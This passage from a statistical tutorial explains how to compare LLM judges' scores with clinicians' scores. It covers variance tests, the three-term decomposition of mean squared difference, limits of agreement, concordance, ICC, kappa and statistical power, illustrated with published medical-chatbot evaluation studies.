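Averaging several clinicians' scores reduces the noise without changing the signal. With three clinicians like the one above, the variance of the independent noise falls from 0.5 to 0.5 / 3 = 0.17, so the total variance falls from 1.5 to 1.17. The judge with a variance of 1.5 has exactly the same variance as a single clinician but a higher variance than the panel average, so it would fail the test of equal variances in a large enough study. Yet its correlation with the panel average is 0.53, compared with 0.47 for one clinician, because the panel average is a more accurate standard.

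A fourth clinician with the same 1.0 of signal and 0.5 of noise would also fail against the panel average in a large study, even though they grade exactly as well as the other three. A compressed judge with 0.5 of signal and 0.67 of noise could pass because its total variance of 1.17 matches the panel average's, although it correlates less well with the panel than the fourth clinician does.

The choice between comparing an LLM grader with one clinician and comparing it with a panel's average matters more when individual ratings are noisier. Among the 27 clinicians who rated chatbot replies for Weilnhammer and colleagues, two ratings of the same item correlated at only 0.41. If the clinicians had similar variances and independent noise, noise made up 59% of a single clinician's variance, and averaging three clinicians would have cut the total variance by 39%. In contrast, the nine annotators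 in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. Averaging all nine would have reduced the variance by only about 3%, so a variance test would have given much the same result against one annotator as against the panel's average.

In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five medical experts to rate how well an LLM judge's assessment of each simulated consultation matched their own opinion. They averaged the five ratings for each consultation to reduce variability between raters. The averages varied little, and they interpret the narrowest ranges as a sign of minimal variability across consultations. However, averaging five people's ratings would narrow the range even if they disagreed considerably about individual consultations, so a paper that reports a spread should also state how many people's scores went into each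 value.

### Spread across repeated runs

An LLM judge may give the same response different scores on different runs. The variance across runs measures how repeatable the judge is, while the variance across responses measures how widely it spreads its scores. A judge that gave every response a 3 would be perfectly repeatable but would not distinguish between responses.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of LLMs for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times on the same answers. The standard deviation of its scores for a single answer averaged 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the criterion. When three different judges scored the same answers, the standard deviation between them was 0.100 to 0.221, a disagreement that rerunning one judge would not have revealed. For example, Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 0.898 for faithfulness to the source material, while GPT-4o mini gave 0.823.

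Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each combination of simulated user and chatbot three times, with a new conversation each time. The intraclass correlation, which here estimates the share of variance due to stable differences between combinations, was 0.75 for one run and 0.9 for the average of three. The remaining quarter of the variance for one run includes both changes in the conversations and any inconsistency in the judge's scoring. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to score the same transcripts repeatedly.

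Repeated scores of the same response may not be independent. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, models often gave the same answer in a large majority of trials, so the paper counted each model configuration, rather than each trial, as one observation. A developer who entered ten runs on each of 20 responses as 200 independent scores would greatly overstate the amount of evidence.

The best argument for testing means and variances together comes from a study with repeated measurements. In *To have value, comparisons of high-throughput phenotyping methods need statistical tests*, McGrath, Siebers and colleagues (2024) tested whether a laser scanner could replace a tape measure for the height of sorghum plants. Five people measured every plot, and the scanner passed through each plot five times. A t-test found no significant bias (p = 0.47), and F-tests within plots showed that the scanner's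 readings usually varied less than the people's. Using limits of agreement, McGrath and colleagues would have rejected the scanner, because the tape measurements varied too much for any method to agree with them closely. They therefore recommend a t-test for bias and an F-test for precision.

Clinicians are inconsistent too, so a judge could likewise disagree with them mainly because their scores are noisy. An analogous study would have both the judge and the clinicians score the same responses several times. The ordinary F-test would then be appropriate even though the responses are shared, as Yee points out, because random errors on repeated measurements are independent between methods. But people may remember a response and their earlier score, which would make them look more repeatable than they are. It is also less clear that a judge and clinicians measure the same thing than it was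 for the scanner and tape measure in the sorghum study, which both plainly measured height. Low variance across a judge's runs could just as well mean that it consistently gives higher scores to long or polite responses.

McGrath and colleagues also reanalysed Bland and Altman's data on two devices that measure how fast people can breathe out. They concluded from a pooled F-test (p = 0.28) that the devices had equal variance and equivalent quality. In the original analysis, repeatability was 43 litres per minute for the larger device and 56 for the smaller one, a variance ratio of about 1.7. With 17 people measured twice on each device, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.6 to 4.5, so the smaller device could have had more than four times the variance of the larger one.

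### Range compression in published results

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M showed compression on a much larger scale than Judge C. The 23 human raters were native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, chosen to represent ordinary chatbot users rather than for clinical training. The raters and both LLM judges marked health answers from three models as "Yes", "Somewhat" or "No" on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

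The paper measured spread by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which was 0.29 for the humans and 0.04 for the automated judges. It describes GPT-4o's scores as especially narrow. A second analysis gives 0.273 and 0.066. The coefficient exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the judges' average scores were higher, and a higher average lowers the coefficient even when the standard deviation is the same. The study did not test for equal variances. It used Mann-Whitney tests, which respond to differences in the general level of two sets of scores, and found significant differences on all four criteria.

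The two judges correlated at 0.40 with each other but at only about 0.13 with the human raters. Li, Li and colleagues found correlations between 0.40 and 0.94, with a median of 0.69, in 13 healthcare studies that compared judges with experts, so 0.13 is far below the lowest of these. A judge can compress its scores and still correlate well with humans, as Judge C did at 0.82. But a judge that almost always picks the top option on a three-option scale can rarely register a difference between answers. If a judge objected to 2% of answers and humans objected to 30%, their correlation could be at most 0.22, even if the humans also objected to every answer the judge did.

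The human raters' wide spread also includes some noise. Their scores varied about 1.5 times as much in Malayalam as in Hindi, and the paper suggests linguistic ambiguity or less familiar evaluators as possible reasons. Such noise would also have lowered the correlation with the judges. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.40, which indicates that their small variations followed some pattern that the human raters mostly didn't share.

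Leniency can compress the spread of scores, because scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary. On a scale from 1 to 5, a grader with an average of 4.8 can have a variance of at most (5 − 4.8) × (4.8 − 1) = 0.76 in a large sample, so it could not match the clinician's 1.33. One of the LLM judges in Park and colleagues' study averaged 9.81 out of 10, which limits its standard deviation to about 1.3, while the experts' was 1.70. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a safety evaluation for mental-health chatbots, the judge gave the top rating, "Best Practice", 88% of the time, and 15 clinicians gave it 46% of the time. If each rating counts only as "Best Practice" or not, the variances are 0.11 and 0.25. A test of means and a test of variances would both flag this judge because of the same leniency.

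In extreme cases, the scores have no variance to analyse. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of medical information in two languages, found that its judge and human annotators gave identical scores to all 230 responses on two criteria. It reported no weighted kappa for either criterion because the scores hardly varied.

Many researchers look for compression by comparing errors on weak and strong responses. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) did this for twelve LLM judges of student essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. The paper takes this as a sign of strong compression, but weak correlation with the human scores would produce part of this pattern even without compression. The judges' correlations with the human scores were between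 0.47 and 0.56. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 and the same variance as the humans would, on average, place essays only half as far from the mean as the humans did. Judge A shows the same effect, since it gives a 3 to both the response the clinician scored lowest and the one the clinician scored highest. Comparing the variances directly would separate compression from a weak correlation.

An LLM judge's scores can be more spread out than people's. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a study of an AI counsellor, Gemini 3's scores had a wider spread than those of either of two human raters, and it gave low scores somewhat more often. Its average over 2,088 ratings was within 0.05 points of both humans' averages. Weighted kappa was 0.675 between the humans, 0.770 between Gemini and one of them, and 0.877 between Gemini and the other. With that many ratings, a test of equal variances might well have rejected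 Gemini, even though it agreed with each human better than the humans agreed with each other.

A difference in spread is also easy to remove. *MedHELM* (2025), a benchmark of LLMs on medical tasks, compared a jury of LLMs with clinicians. To remove "scale biases", it first subtracted each rater's average from their scores and divided by their standard deviation, which gives every rater a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then calculated an intraclass correlation, which for one judge and one clinician on this scale equals 2r / (1 + r). Judge C would get 0.90 despite its compressed scores. A developer could similarly rescale any judge to match the clinicians' average and variance. The judge would then pass both tests on those responses, but its correlation with the clinicians would not change.

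## Equal averages and spreads without agreement on individual responses

An LLM judge and a clinician can have equal means and equal variances across every response a chatbot will ever write, making both null hypotheses true, and still disagree about which responses deserve high scores. For example, a judge could reverse the clinician's scale, giving a 5 where the clinician gives a 1, a 4 where the clinician gives a 2, and so on. It would score the ten responses in the running example 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, with the same mean (3.0) and variance (1.33) as the clinician's scores.

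### Splitting the disagreement into three terms

The mean squared difference measures how far two graders are from agreement. It is the average, over all responses, of the squared gap between their scores. It is 0 only if the graders give the same score to every response, and a two-point gap counts as much as four one-point gaps.

It can be split into parts in three steps. First, for any list of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Applied to the differences between the two graders' scores, this gives (M₁ − M₂)² plus the variance of the differences. Second, that variance is s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂, the formula that explained the advantage of the paired t-test. Third, s₁² + s₂² equals (s₁ − s₂)² + 2 × s₁ × s₂. Putting these together:

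mean squared difference = (M₁ − M₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2 × s₁ × s₂ × (1 − r)

The identity is exact if the variances are calculated by dividing by n instead of n − 1, which makes the clinician's variance 1.2 instead of 1.33. Its parts are a mean term, a spread term and a correlation term. A mean test checks the first and a variance test checks the second, but neither checks the correlation term.

| Judge | Mean term | Spread term | Correlation term | Mean squared difference |
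|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

Judge A is the only judge that passes every test of means and variances, but it disagrees with the clinician at least four times as much as either of the other judges.

When the means and variances are equal, only the correlation term is left, and the mean squared difference is 2 × s² × (1 − r). It ranges from 0, for a judge that matches the clinician on every response, to 4 × s², for the upside-down judge. A judge that gave every response the clinician's average score would have a mean squared difference of s². A judge with the clinician's mean and variance therefore does better than this constant score only if its correlation with the clinician is above 0.5. Judge A's mean squared difference is 2.4, twice the 1.2 that a judge would get by always giving a 3. Some published judges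 may also do worse than a constant score, since the correlations that Li, Li and colleagues collected from healthcare studies went as low as 0.40.

A judge that correlates imperfectly with the clinician has the smallest error when its scores vary less than the clinician's. For a given correlation r, the best standard deviation for the judge is r times the clinician's standard deviation, s. At r = 0.5, a judge with a standard deviation of 0.5s has a mean squared difference of 0.75s², compared with 1.0s² for a judge with a standard deviation of s. A test of equal variances would favour the second judge, despite its larger error.

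A developer can remove the mean and spread terms by shifting and rescaling the judge's scores. Subtracting 0.5 from all of Judge B's scores halves its mean squared difference to 0.25. Stretching Judge C's scores to match the clinician's spread removes its spread term of 0.42, but its mean squared difference falls only from 0.6 to 0.44 because the correlation term grows from 0.18 to 0.44. The correlation term is proportional to the judge's standard deviation, so it understated the disagreement while Judge C's scores were compressed.

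*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to explain a problem in training neural networks. On eight datasets, the correlation between a model's predictions and the correct values stopped improving while the squared error was still falling. The paper points out that training can reduce the error by adjusting the average and spread of the predictions, with little effect on their correlation with the correct values. A developer who revises a judge's prompt until its error falls could likewise mistake a closer match in average and spread for better agreement on individual responses. Checking which term of the identity has shrunk can help avoid this mistake.

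### Limits of agreement

The mean squared difference is in squared points, which are hard to relate to a rubric. Bland and Altman proposed limits of agreement, which are in ordinary points:

limits = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them fall between the limits. Judge A's limits are −3.2 to 3.2, so on a 1-to-5 scale its score on a single response is almost useless for predicting the clinician's. Judge B's limits are −0.5 to 1.5, and Judge C's are −1.6 to 1.6.

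Bland and Altman's data on two devices for measuring how fast people breathe out pass both tests, even though the devices don't agree. On the first reading from each of the 17 people, a paired t-test gives p of about 0.82 and the Pitman-Morgan test gives about 0.75. The average difference was only −2.1 litres per minute, but the limits of agreement ran from −79.7 to 75.5, which Bland and Altman judged unacceptable for clinical use. They suggested that a difference of 10 litres per minute would be too small to affect treatment.

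In Bland and Altman's second example, two monitors of oxygen in the blood differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.70, so a test of equal means would reject equality. But the limits of agreement were −2.0 to 2.8, and Bland and Altman were confident that the new monitor could replace the old one. The same test would have passed the two devices in their first example, despite their disagreement.

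Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with an LLM in *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool*. They had GPT-4o appraise 28 clinical guidelines on monitoring drug levels in patients using AGREE II, a standard checklist for judging how well a guideline was developed and reported. Two to four trained people normally apply the checklist, taking about an hour and a half each, whereas GPT-4o took about three minutes. The researchers compared its percentage scores with human scores published earlier.

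The average difference between GPT-4o's and people's scores for clarity of presentation was −0.2 percentage points, with limits from −35.2 to 35.0. If people gave a guideline 60%, GPT-4o could plausibly have given it anything from 25% to 95%. With 28 guidelines, a paired t-test on these differences would give p of about 0.95.

Wang and colleagues describe clarity as GPT-4o's best domain. For stakeholder involvement, GPT-4o scored 22.3 points too high on average, but the limits of −13.2 to 53.8 were about as wide as those for clarity. Its errors therefore varied about as much between individual guidelines in both domains, and subtracting a constant would have removed much of its apparent disadvantage on stakeholder involvement. Across all domains, the average difference was 12.5 points, with limits from −30.6 to 55.5. These figures can't be applied to LLM judges of chatbot answers, because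 GPT-4o was grading long published documents, and chatbot answers are much shorter and graded with different rubrics.

Limits of agreement are the usual method for measuring agreement in medicine. Zaki and colleagues found them in 85% of the studies they reviewed, and more than half of those used no other method. But the calculation assumes that the average and spread of the differences are the same at every level of quality. Judge C violates this assumption because it overrates weak responses and underrates strong ones. Its limits are still centred on 0, so they don't show the pattern. Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in GPT-4o, which scored good guidelines higher than people did and weak ones lower.

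A Bland-Altman plot can reveal such patterns by showing the difference between each pair of scores against their average. However, the plot has an overall slope only when the graders' variances differ, a relationship the Pitman-Morgan test also relies on. Judge A's plot has no overall slope, even though Judge A also overrates the worst response and underrates the best. This may explain the conflicting evidence about the Agent in Park and colleagues' study. The Agent's scores were almost exactly as spread out as the experts', so a standard plot would have looked almost level even if the two sets of scores were uncorrelated.

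The limits are also estimates. Bland and Altman give the standard error of each limit as roughly √(3 × S² / n), where S is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of responses. With ten responses, the 95% confidence interval for Judge B's upper limit of 1.5 runs from about 0.9 to 2.2. A small validation study can therefore leave it unclear whether a judge's errors rarely exceed one point or often reach two.

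### The concordance coefficient

Lin introduced the concordance coefficient in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). It compares the mean squared difference with the value it would have if the graders kept their means and variances but their scores were uncorrelated:

concordance = 1 − mean squared difference / (s₁² + s₂² + (M₁ − M₂)²)

For Judge A, this is 1 − 2.4/2.4 = 0. For Judge B it is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.80, and for Judge C 1 − 0.6/1.4 = 0.57. The coefficient also equals the correlation multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when the means or spreads differ. Judge C's correlation of 0.82 is multiplied by 0.70 because its scores are compressed.

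Pandit and Schuller (2019) prove in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient* that a smaller error doesn't guarantee a higher concordance. Suppose a judge scored every response one point above the clinician, except the last, which the clinician already gave a 5. Its mean squared difference would be 0.9, worse than Judge C's 0.6, but its concordance would be 0.69, better than Judge C's 0.57. Concordance also depends on how well a judge separates good responses from bad ones, while the mean squared difference depends only on the size of the errors.

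The coefficient has no units, so a reader can't tell from a value of 0.80 whether a typical error is half a point or two points. The tutorial *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data* makes this criticism and adds that it can be very hard to decide what value is high enough.

### The two intraclass correlations

Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain the main versions of the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance due to stable differences between the things scored. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between graders, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. For two graders, the consistency ICC is:

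consistency = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)

The absolute-agreement ICC adds the estimated variance due to different averages to the denominator. Judge B has a consistency ICC of 0.89 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.82, and the gap reflects its leniency. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both, since a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of bias. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that consistency is enough for identifying the highest and lowest items, but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement.

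Judge C has a consistency ICC of 0.57 and an absolute agreement ICC of 0.60. Absolute agreement is slightly higher because its formula allows for some chance difference between the averages, and Judge C's average is the same as the clinician's. The consistency ICC is also much lower than Judge C's correlation of 0.82, although Judge C never ranks two responses in the opposite order from the clinician. Shifting all of a judge's scores equally doesn't change the consistency ICC, but compressing them lowers it, so it isn't a pure measure of ranking.

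The gap between absolute agreement and consistency can show how much a correction for severity would help. *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation* (Jade and Yartsev, 2025) compared ChatGPT's marks with a human expert's on 557 answers from postgraduate medical students. ChatGPT marked 1.34 points lower on average on a ten-point scale. Its absolute agreement was 0.20 and its consistency 0.27, so agreement would still be poor after correcting for the harshness. The paper gives two sets of limits of agreement. The set that fits its reported average, −5.2 to 2.5, implies that about two-thirds of the mean squared difference would remain after the correction.

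ChatGPT's marks were also very repeatable in that study, with differences between five grading sessions accounting for 0.01% of their variance. They agreed better with the human marks on checklist items, such as naming four ways to support a patient's breathing, than on items that required students to justify a treatment with evidence (average consistency 0.21 and 0.07). Because each answer had only one human mark, it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the human grading.

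*Application of Bland-Altman Method in Comparing Transrectal and Transabdominal Ultrasonography* groups the ICC with correlation and the paired t-test as inappropriate for comparing methods. That seems too harsh, since Judge A scores 0 on the ICC but gets a perfect result on the t-test. But like the concordance coefficient, the ICC can't show how many points apart two scores are likely to be.

### Weighted kappa

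Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Quadratic weights square each difference between scores, so the observed disagreement is the mean squared difference. The chance disagreement is the average squared difference over every possible pairing of a judge's score with a clinician's score, which is the denominator in Lin's formula. Quadratically weighted kappa therefore equals the concordance coefficient when both divide by n.

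Other weights give very different results. With linear weights, which count a two-point gap as twice a one-point gap, Judge B's kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Unweighted kappa, which counts any mismatch as complete disagreement, is only 0.34. It also ranks Judge A above Judge C, because both match the clinician on four responses but Judge C would be expected to get more matches by chance. Readers therefore need to know which weights a paper used to interpret its kappa for a graded scale.

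| Judge | Limits of agreement | Concordance and quadratic kappa | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Linear kappa | Unweighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.2 to 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| C | −1.6 to 1.6 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Kappa also depends on how common each category is (its prevalence). Suppose a judge flags 90% of the replies that clinicians consider unsafe and clears 90% of those they consider safe. Its verdicts match theirs 90% of the time whatever the mix of replies. Kappa is 0.80 if half the replies are unsafe, 0.59 if 10% are, and 0.24 if 2% are. It falls because two graders who both clear most replies would often agree by chance.

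The low kappa partly reflects a real problem. When only 2% of replies are unsafe, about 85% of the judge's flags are false alarms, and someone has to review them. But a reader comparing a kappa of 0.80 from one study with 0.24 from another might wrongly conclude that the first judge was better at spotting unsafe replies. Reporting the share of unsafe replies caught and the share of safe replies cleared avoids this mistake.

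### The range of quality in the sample

Correlation, concordance and the ICC also depend on how much the sampled responses differ. The two clinicians in the earlier example, each with a signal variance of 1.0 and a noise variance of 0.5, correlate at 0.67. If the signal variance were twice as large, the correlation would be 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.80, and if it were half as large, the correlation would be 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.50. The clinicians are equally accurate in all three samples. The variance of their differences is 1.0 in each, so the limits of agreement stay at −1.96 to 1.96.

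In Bland and Altman's breathing data, the two devices correlated at 0.94 overall, but at 0.88 among people with readings below 500 litres per minute and at 0.90 among those above. They wrote that it would be absurd to conclude that agreement was worse in both subgroups than in the whole group.

Developers who choose responses for a validation study can unintentionally raise these coefficients. Shen and colleagues, for example, drew equally from four bands of performance, which probably produced higher kappas than a random sample of outputs would have. If a study went further and mixed excellent answers with deliberately terrible ones, almost any judge would get a high correlation.

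Limits of agreement have the opposite weakness. If nearly all responses deserve a 4 or a 5, two graders' scores will rarely be far apart, and the limits will be narrow even if the judge can't distinguish a 4 from a 5. A validation study therefore needs both kinds of measure, along with the spread of the clinicians' scores.

### Four judges of mental-health replies

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) introduced MentalAlign-70k, one of the largest datasets comparing LLM judges with clinical experts. It contains 1,000 single-turn conversations about mental health, each with ten replies, nine of them written by LLMs. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, giving 70,000 ratings per judge. The analysis left out each judge's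 scores for replies from its own model family.

The judges were more lenient than the experts on average in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute, and GPT-4o's average for empathy was 0.82 points above the experts'. For each combination, Badawi and colleagues reported ICCs for consistency and absolute agreement. For guidance and informativeness, consistency was between 0.85 and 0.95, while absolute agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.92. Results were weaker for safety and relevance, with consistency from 0.26 to 0.73 and absolute agreement from 0.12 to 0.74.

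These ICCs measure agreement between average scores, not agreement on individual replies. The paper averaged each judge's scores over the conversations, leaving one figure per model for each attribute, and then calculated the ICCs from nine pairs of averages. Averaging about 1,000 replies cancels most individual errors. It also leaves few data points, so the confidence intervals are wide. For example, Claude's consistency on safety was 0.69, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.96.

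An appendix gives the mean squared difference on individual replies, along with the averages and standard deviations. Together these are enough to calculate all three terms and the correlation. The results for Claude on four attributes are:

| Attribute | Mean squared difference | Mean term | Spread term | Correlation term | Correlation on single replies | Published consistency ICC | Published absolute-agreement ICC |
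|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Safety | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Empathy | 1.18 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Understanding | 1.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Claude's scores for understanding, which measures how well a reply reflects the user's situation, came close to the case imagined at the start of this section. Their average was 0.03 points from the experts', and their standard deviation was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the experts. Claude would nearly always have passed both a mean test and a variance test in a study of 100 replies. But more than 99% of the mean squared difference between its scores and the experts' came from the correlation term. Giving every reply the experts' average of 4.51 would have reduced that difference from 1.08 to 0.77.

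On single replies, Claude's scores followed the experts' more closely for empathy than for understanding, although the published absolute-agreement ICCs suggest that it judged understanding much better (0.81, against 0.47 for empathy). Leniency accounts for a third of Claude's error on empathy, and a developer could subtract it from the scores. The ICCs help predict how Claude would score whole models, but a clinic checking one reply would need the figures for single replies.

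Badawi and colleagues argue that squared error is a poor measure because it mixes bias that can be corrected with noise that can't. The total does mix them, but splitting it into separate terms solves the problem. Some of the figures they use also aren't mean squared differences. For example, they cite an error of 0.021 for Claude on empathy as misleadingly good, but that number is the residual from the analysis of the nine model averages. The mean squared difference on single replies was 1.18.

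Safety had the smallest mean squared difference of any attribute for all four judges, but also some of the lowest ICCs. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety may take expertise that LLMs lack. The narrow range of scores may also explain the low ICCs, since the experts' average safety scores for the nine models ran only from 4.46 to 4.96. With so little real variation, even a good judge could have a low ICC, and the squared error is small mostly because so many replies deserved a 5.

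The averages still show a serious fault in one judge, o4-mini. It took off an average of 0.03 points per reply for safety, while the experts took off 0.28. Even if every deduction by o4-mini had matched one of the experts', it would have accounted for only about an eighth of what they took off.

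## Why a non-significant difference does not show agreement

In Badawi and colleagues' data, Claude's average score for understanding really was almost equal to the experts'. But a judge can also pass a test of means or variances when its scores differ considerably from the clinicians', because the study had too few responses or too much noise to detect the difference. Anyone who treats a pass as a sign that no important difference exists is relying on this argument:

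1. If the judge's scores differed from the clinicians' by an amount that matters, the test would have detected it.
2. The test detected no difference.
3. So the judge's scores do not differ from the clinicians' by an amount that matters.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is the test result. The first premise is a claim about power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. To support that claim, researchers would have to say how large a difference would matter and show that their study would probably have detected it, but few do. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which offers formulas for choosing how many responses humans should grade, notes that researchers don't usually justify the size of their validation samples and often grade whichever items are convenient.

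Medical researchers have long made the same mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared a drug, octreotide, with injections for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial had 100 patients, although a calculation in its report suggested that it needed 1,800. With 100, it had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the smallest worthwhile difference between the treatments existed. A test at the 0.05 level has the same chance when there is no difference, so a non-significant result gave almost no evidence about which was true. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

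Repeating a small study doesn't help if readers only count the significant results. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five found a significant effect. Together, the trials showed the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Several small validation studies could likewise each find no significant difference between the same lenient LLM grader and clinicians, even though their combined data would clearly show the leniency.

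### How many responses the tests need

Suppose a judge is half a point too lenient on average, and its differences from the clinicians have a standard deviation of 1. With 20 responses, the standard error is 1 / √20 = 0.22, and the average difference must be about 0.47 to be significant in a paired t-test. The true difference of 0.5 is only slightly larger, so the test detects the leniency about 56% of the time, and the judge passes the other 44%.

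Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%. The number of responses this requires is roughly:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × S / shift)²

S is the standard deviation of the differences, 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The formula gives 31 responses for a half-point shift, and a small correction for estimating S from the data raises this to 34. Detecting a quarter-point shift takes 128 responses, about four times as many.

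Variance tests need more data. If the judge's true variance is twice the clinicians' and each grader supplies 20 scores, the F-test detects the difference only about a third of the time. It needs about 66 scores from each grader to reach 80% power. The Pitman-Morgan test has more power when the graders' scores are correlated. At a correlation of 0.7, it detects a doubled variance about half the time with 20 responses and needs slightly fewer than 40 for 80% power.

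The ten responses in the running example are too few for either test. Judge A's differences from the clinician have a standard deviation of 1.63, so a t-test would detect a half-point shift only about 14% of the time. Judge A's average difference is 0 and the t-test gives a p-value of 1, but the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −1.2 to 1.2.

### Small, noisy studies pass more judges

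The table shows how often three judges would pass a paired t-test in studies of different sizes. The standard deviation is for the differences between each judge's scores and the clinicians' scores.

| Judge | 10 responses | 20 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points too lenient, standard deviation 1 | 71% | 44% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.5 points too lenient, standard deviation 2 | 89% | 81% | 30% | under 1% |
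| 0.1 points too lenient, standard deviation 1 | 94% | 93% | 83% | 12% |

A judge that is only 0.1 points too lenient nearly always fails with 1,000 responses, while an erratic judge that is 0.5 points too lenient usually passes with 20. A developer who wants a pass therefore has an incentive to collect few responses. Careless clinicians would also make a pass more likely, because their noise, like the judge's, increases the standard deviation of the differences.

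Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, make the same objection to treating non-rejection as evidence of equivalence. Under this approach, a more precise study needs a smaller observed difference to avoid significance, so equivalence becomes harder to establish. They argue that precision should make it easier, because a precise study gives a better idea of how large the difference is.

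Large studies can reject equality even among judges that are interchangeable for some purposes. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs score their own and each other's answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, and MindEval, in which each model holds ten-turn support sessions with simulated patients in 50 scenarios. For each model on each benchmark, they tested whether the five judges gave equal average scores. All ten tests gave p below 0.001.

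Each MindEval test used 1,250 scores. Based on the published noise estimates, a gap of 0.04 to 0.08 points between two judges on the five-point scale would have been significant. The actual gaps were much larger. For sessions conducted by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judges' averages ranged from about 3.9 to 4.8. Yet four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order, so a developer who only wanted a ranking could have used any of those four.

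The study had no clinicians, so it can't show which judge was closest to them. But the five judges' averages differed, so they couldn't all have matched a clinician panel's average. Passing the test on one task is also weak evidence that a judge would pass on another, since Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

### Scores that are not independent

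The power calculations assume that every response adds independent information. Suppose a judge and a clinician score 100 responses on five criteria each, giving 500 pairs of scores. If the judge is too generous about a response's empathy, it is often too generous about its clarity as well, so the five differences partly repeat each other. The effective number of pairs is:

total pairs / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

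Here k is the number of criteria, and c is the correlation between the differences on any two criteria for the same response. With 100 responses, five criteria and a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 500 / 3.4 = 147. Adding more criteria could never raise it above 100 / 0.6 = 167, so grading more responses is usually a better use of clinicians' time.

If an analyst enters all 500 pairs into a t-test as if they were independent, the standard error will be too small by a factor of √3.4 ≈ 1.84. A judge with no bias on average would then fail the test about 29% of the time instead of 5%.

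Ignoring the pairing has the opposite effect. If the judge's and the clinician's scores have equal variances and correlate at 0.7, an unpaired test overestimates the standard error by a factor of 1.83. With 500 independent pairs, an unbiased judge would fail the test only about 3 times in 10,000. An analyst who made both mistakes with these correlations would get nearly the right standard error by luck. With other correlations, one mistake would outweigh the other, and a reader couldn't tell which from the p-value alone.

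Zhu and colleagues treated repeated sessions from the same scenario as independent in their tests. At worst, this would have inflated the F statistics fivefold on MindEval and tenfold on MT-Bench, which had ten answers per question. The statistics ranged from 200 to 1,280, so the results would still have been highly significant after correcting for this.

They also give a formula for how much a model's average score would vary if the scenarios, the answers and the judge were all drawn at random. With n scenarios, m answers per scenario and one judge, it is:

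variance = scenario variance / n + (answer variance + residual variance) / (n × m) + judge variance

Collecting more answers to the same scenarios reduces only the middle term, and only adding judges reduces the last term. For Claude's answers on MT-Bench, going from one answer per question to ten would lower the total only from 0.44 to 0.43, because nearly all of it comes from differences in severity between the judges. Zhu and colleagues address this by rotating the judges across the answers so that their average differences in severity cancel, but rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

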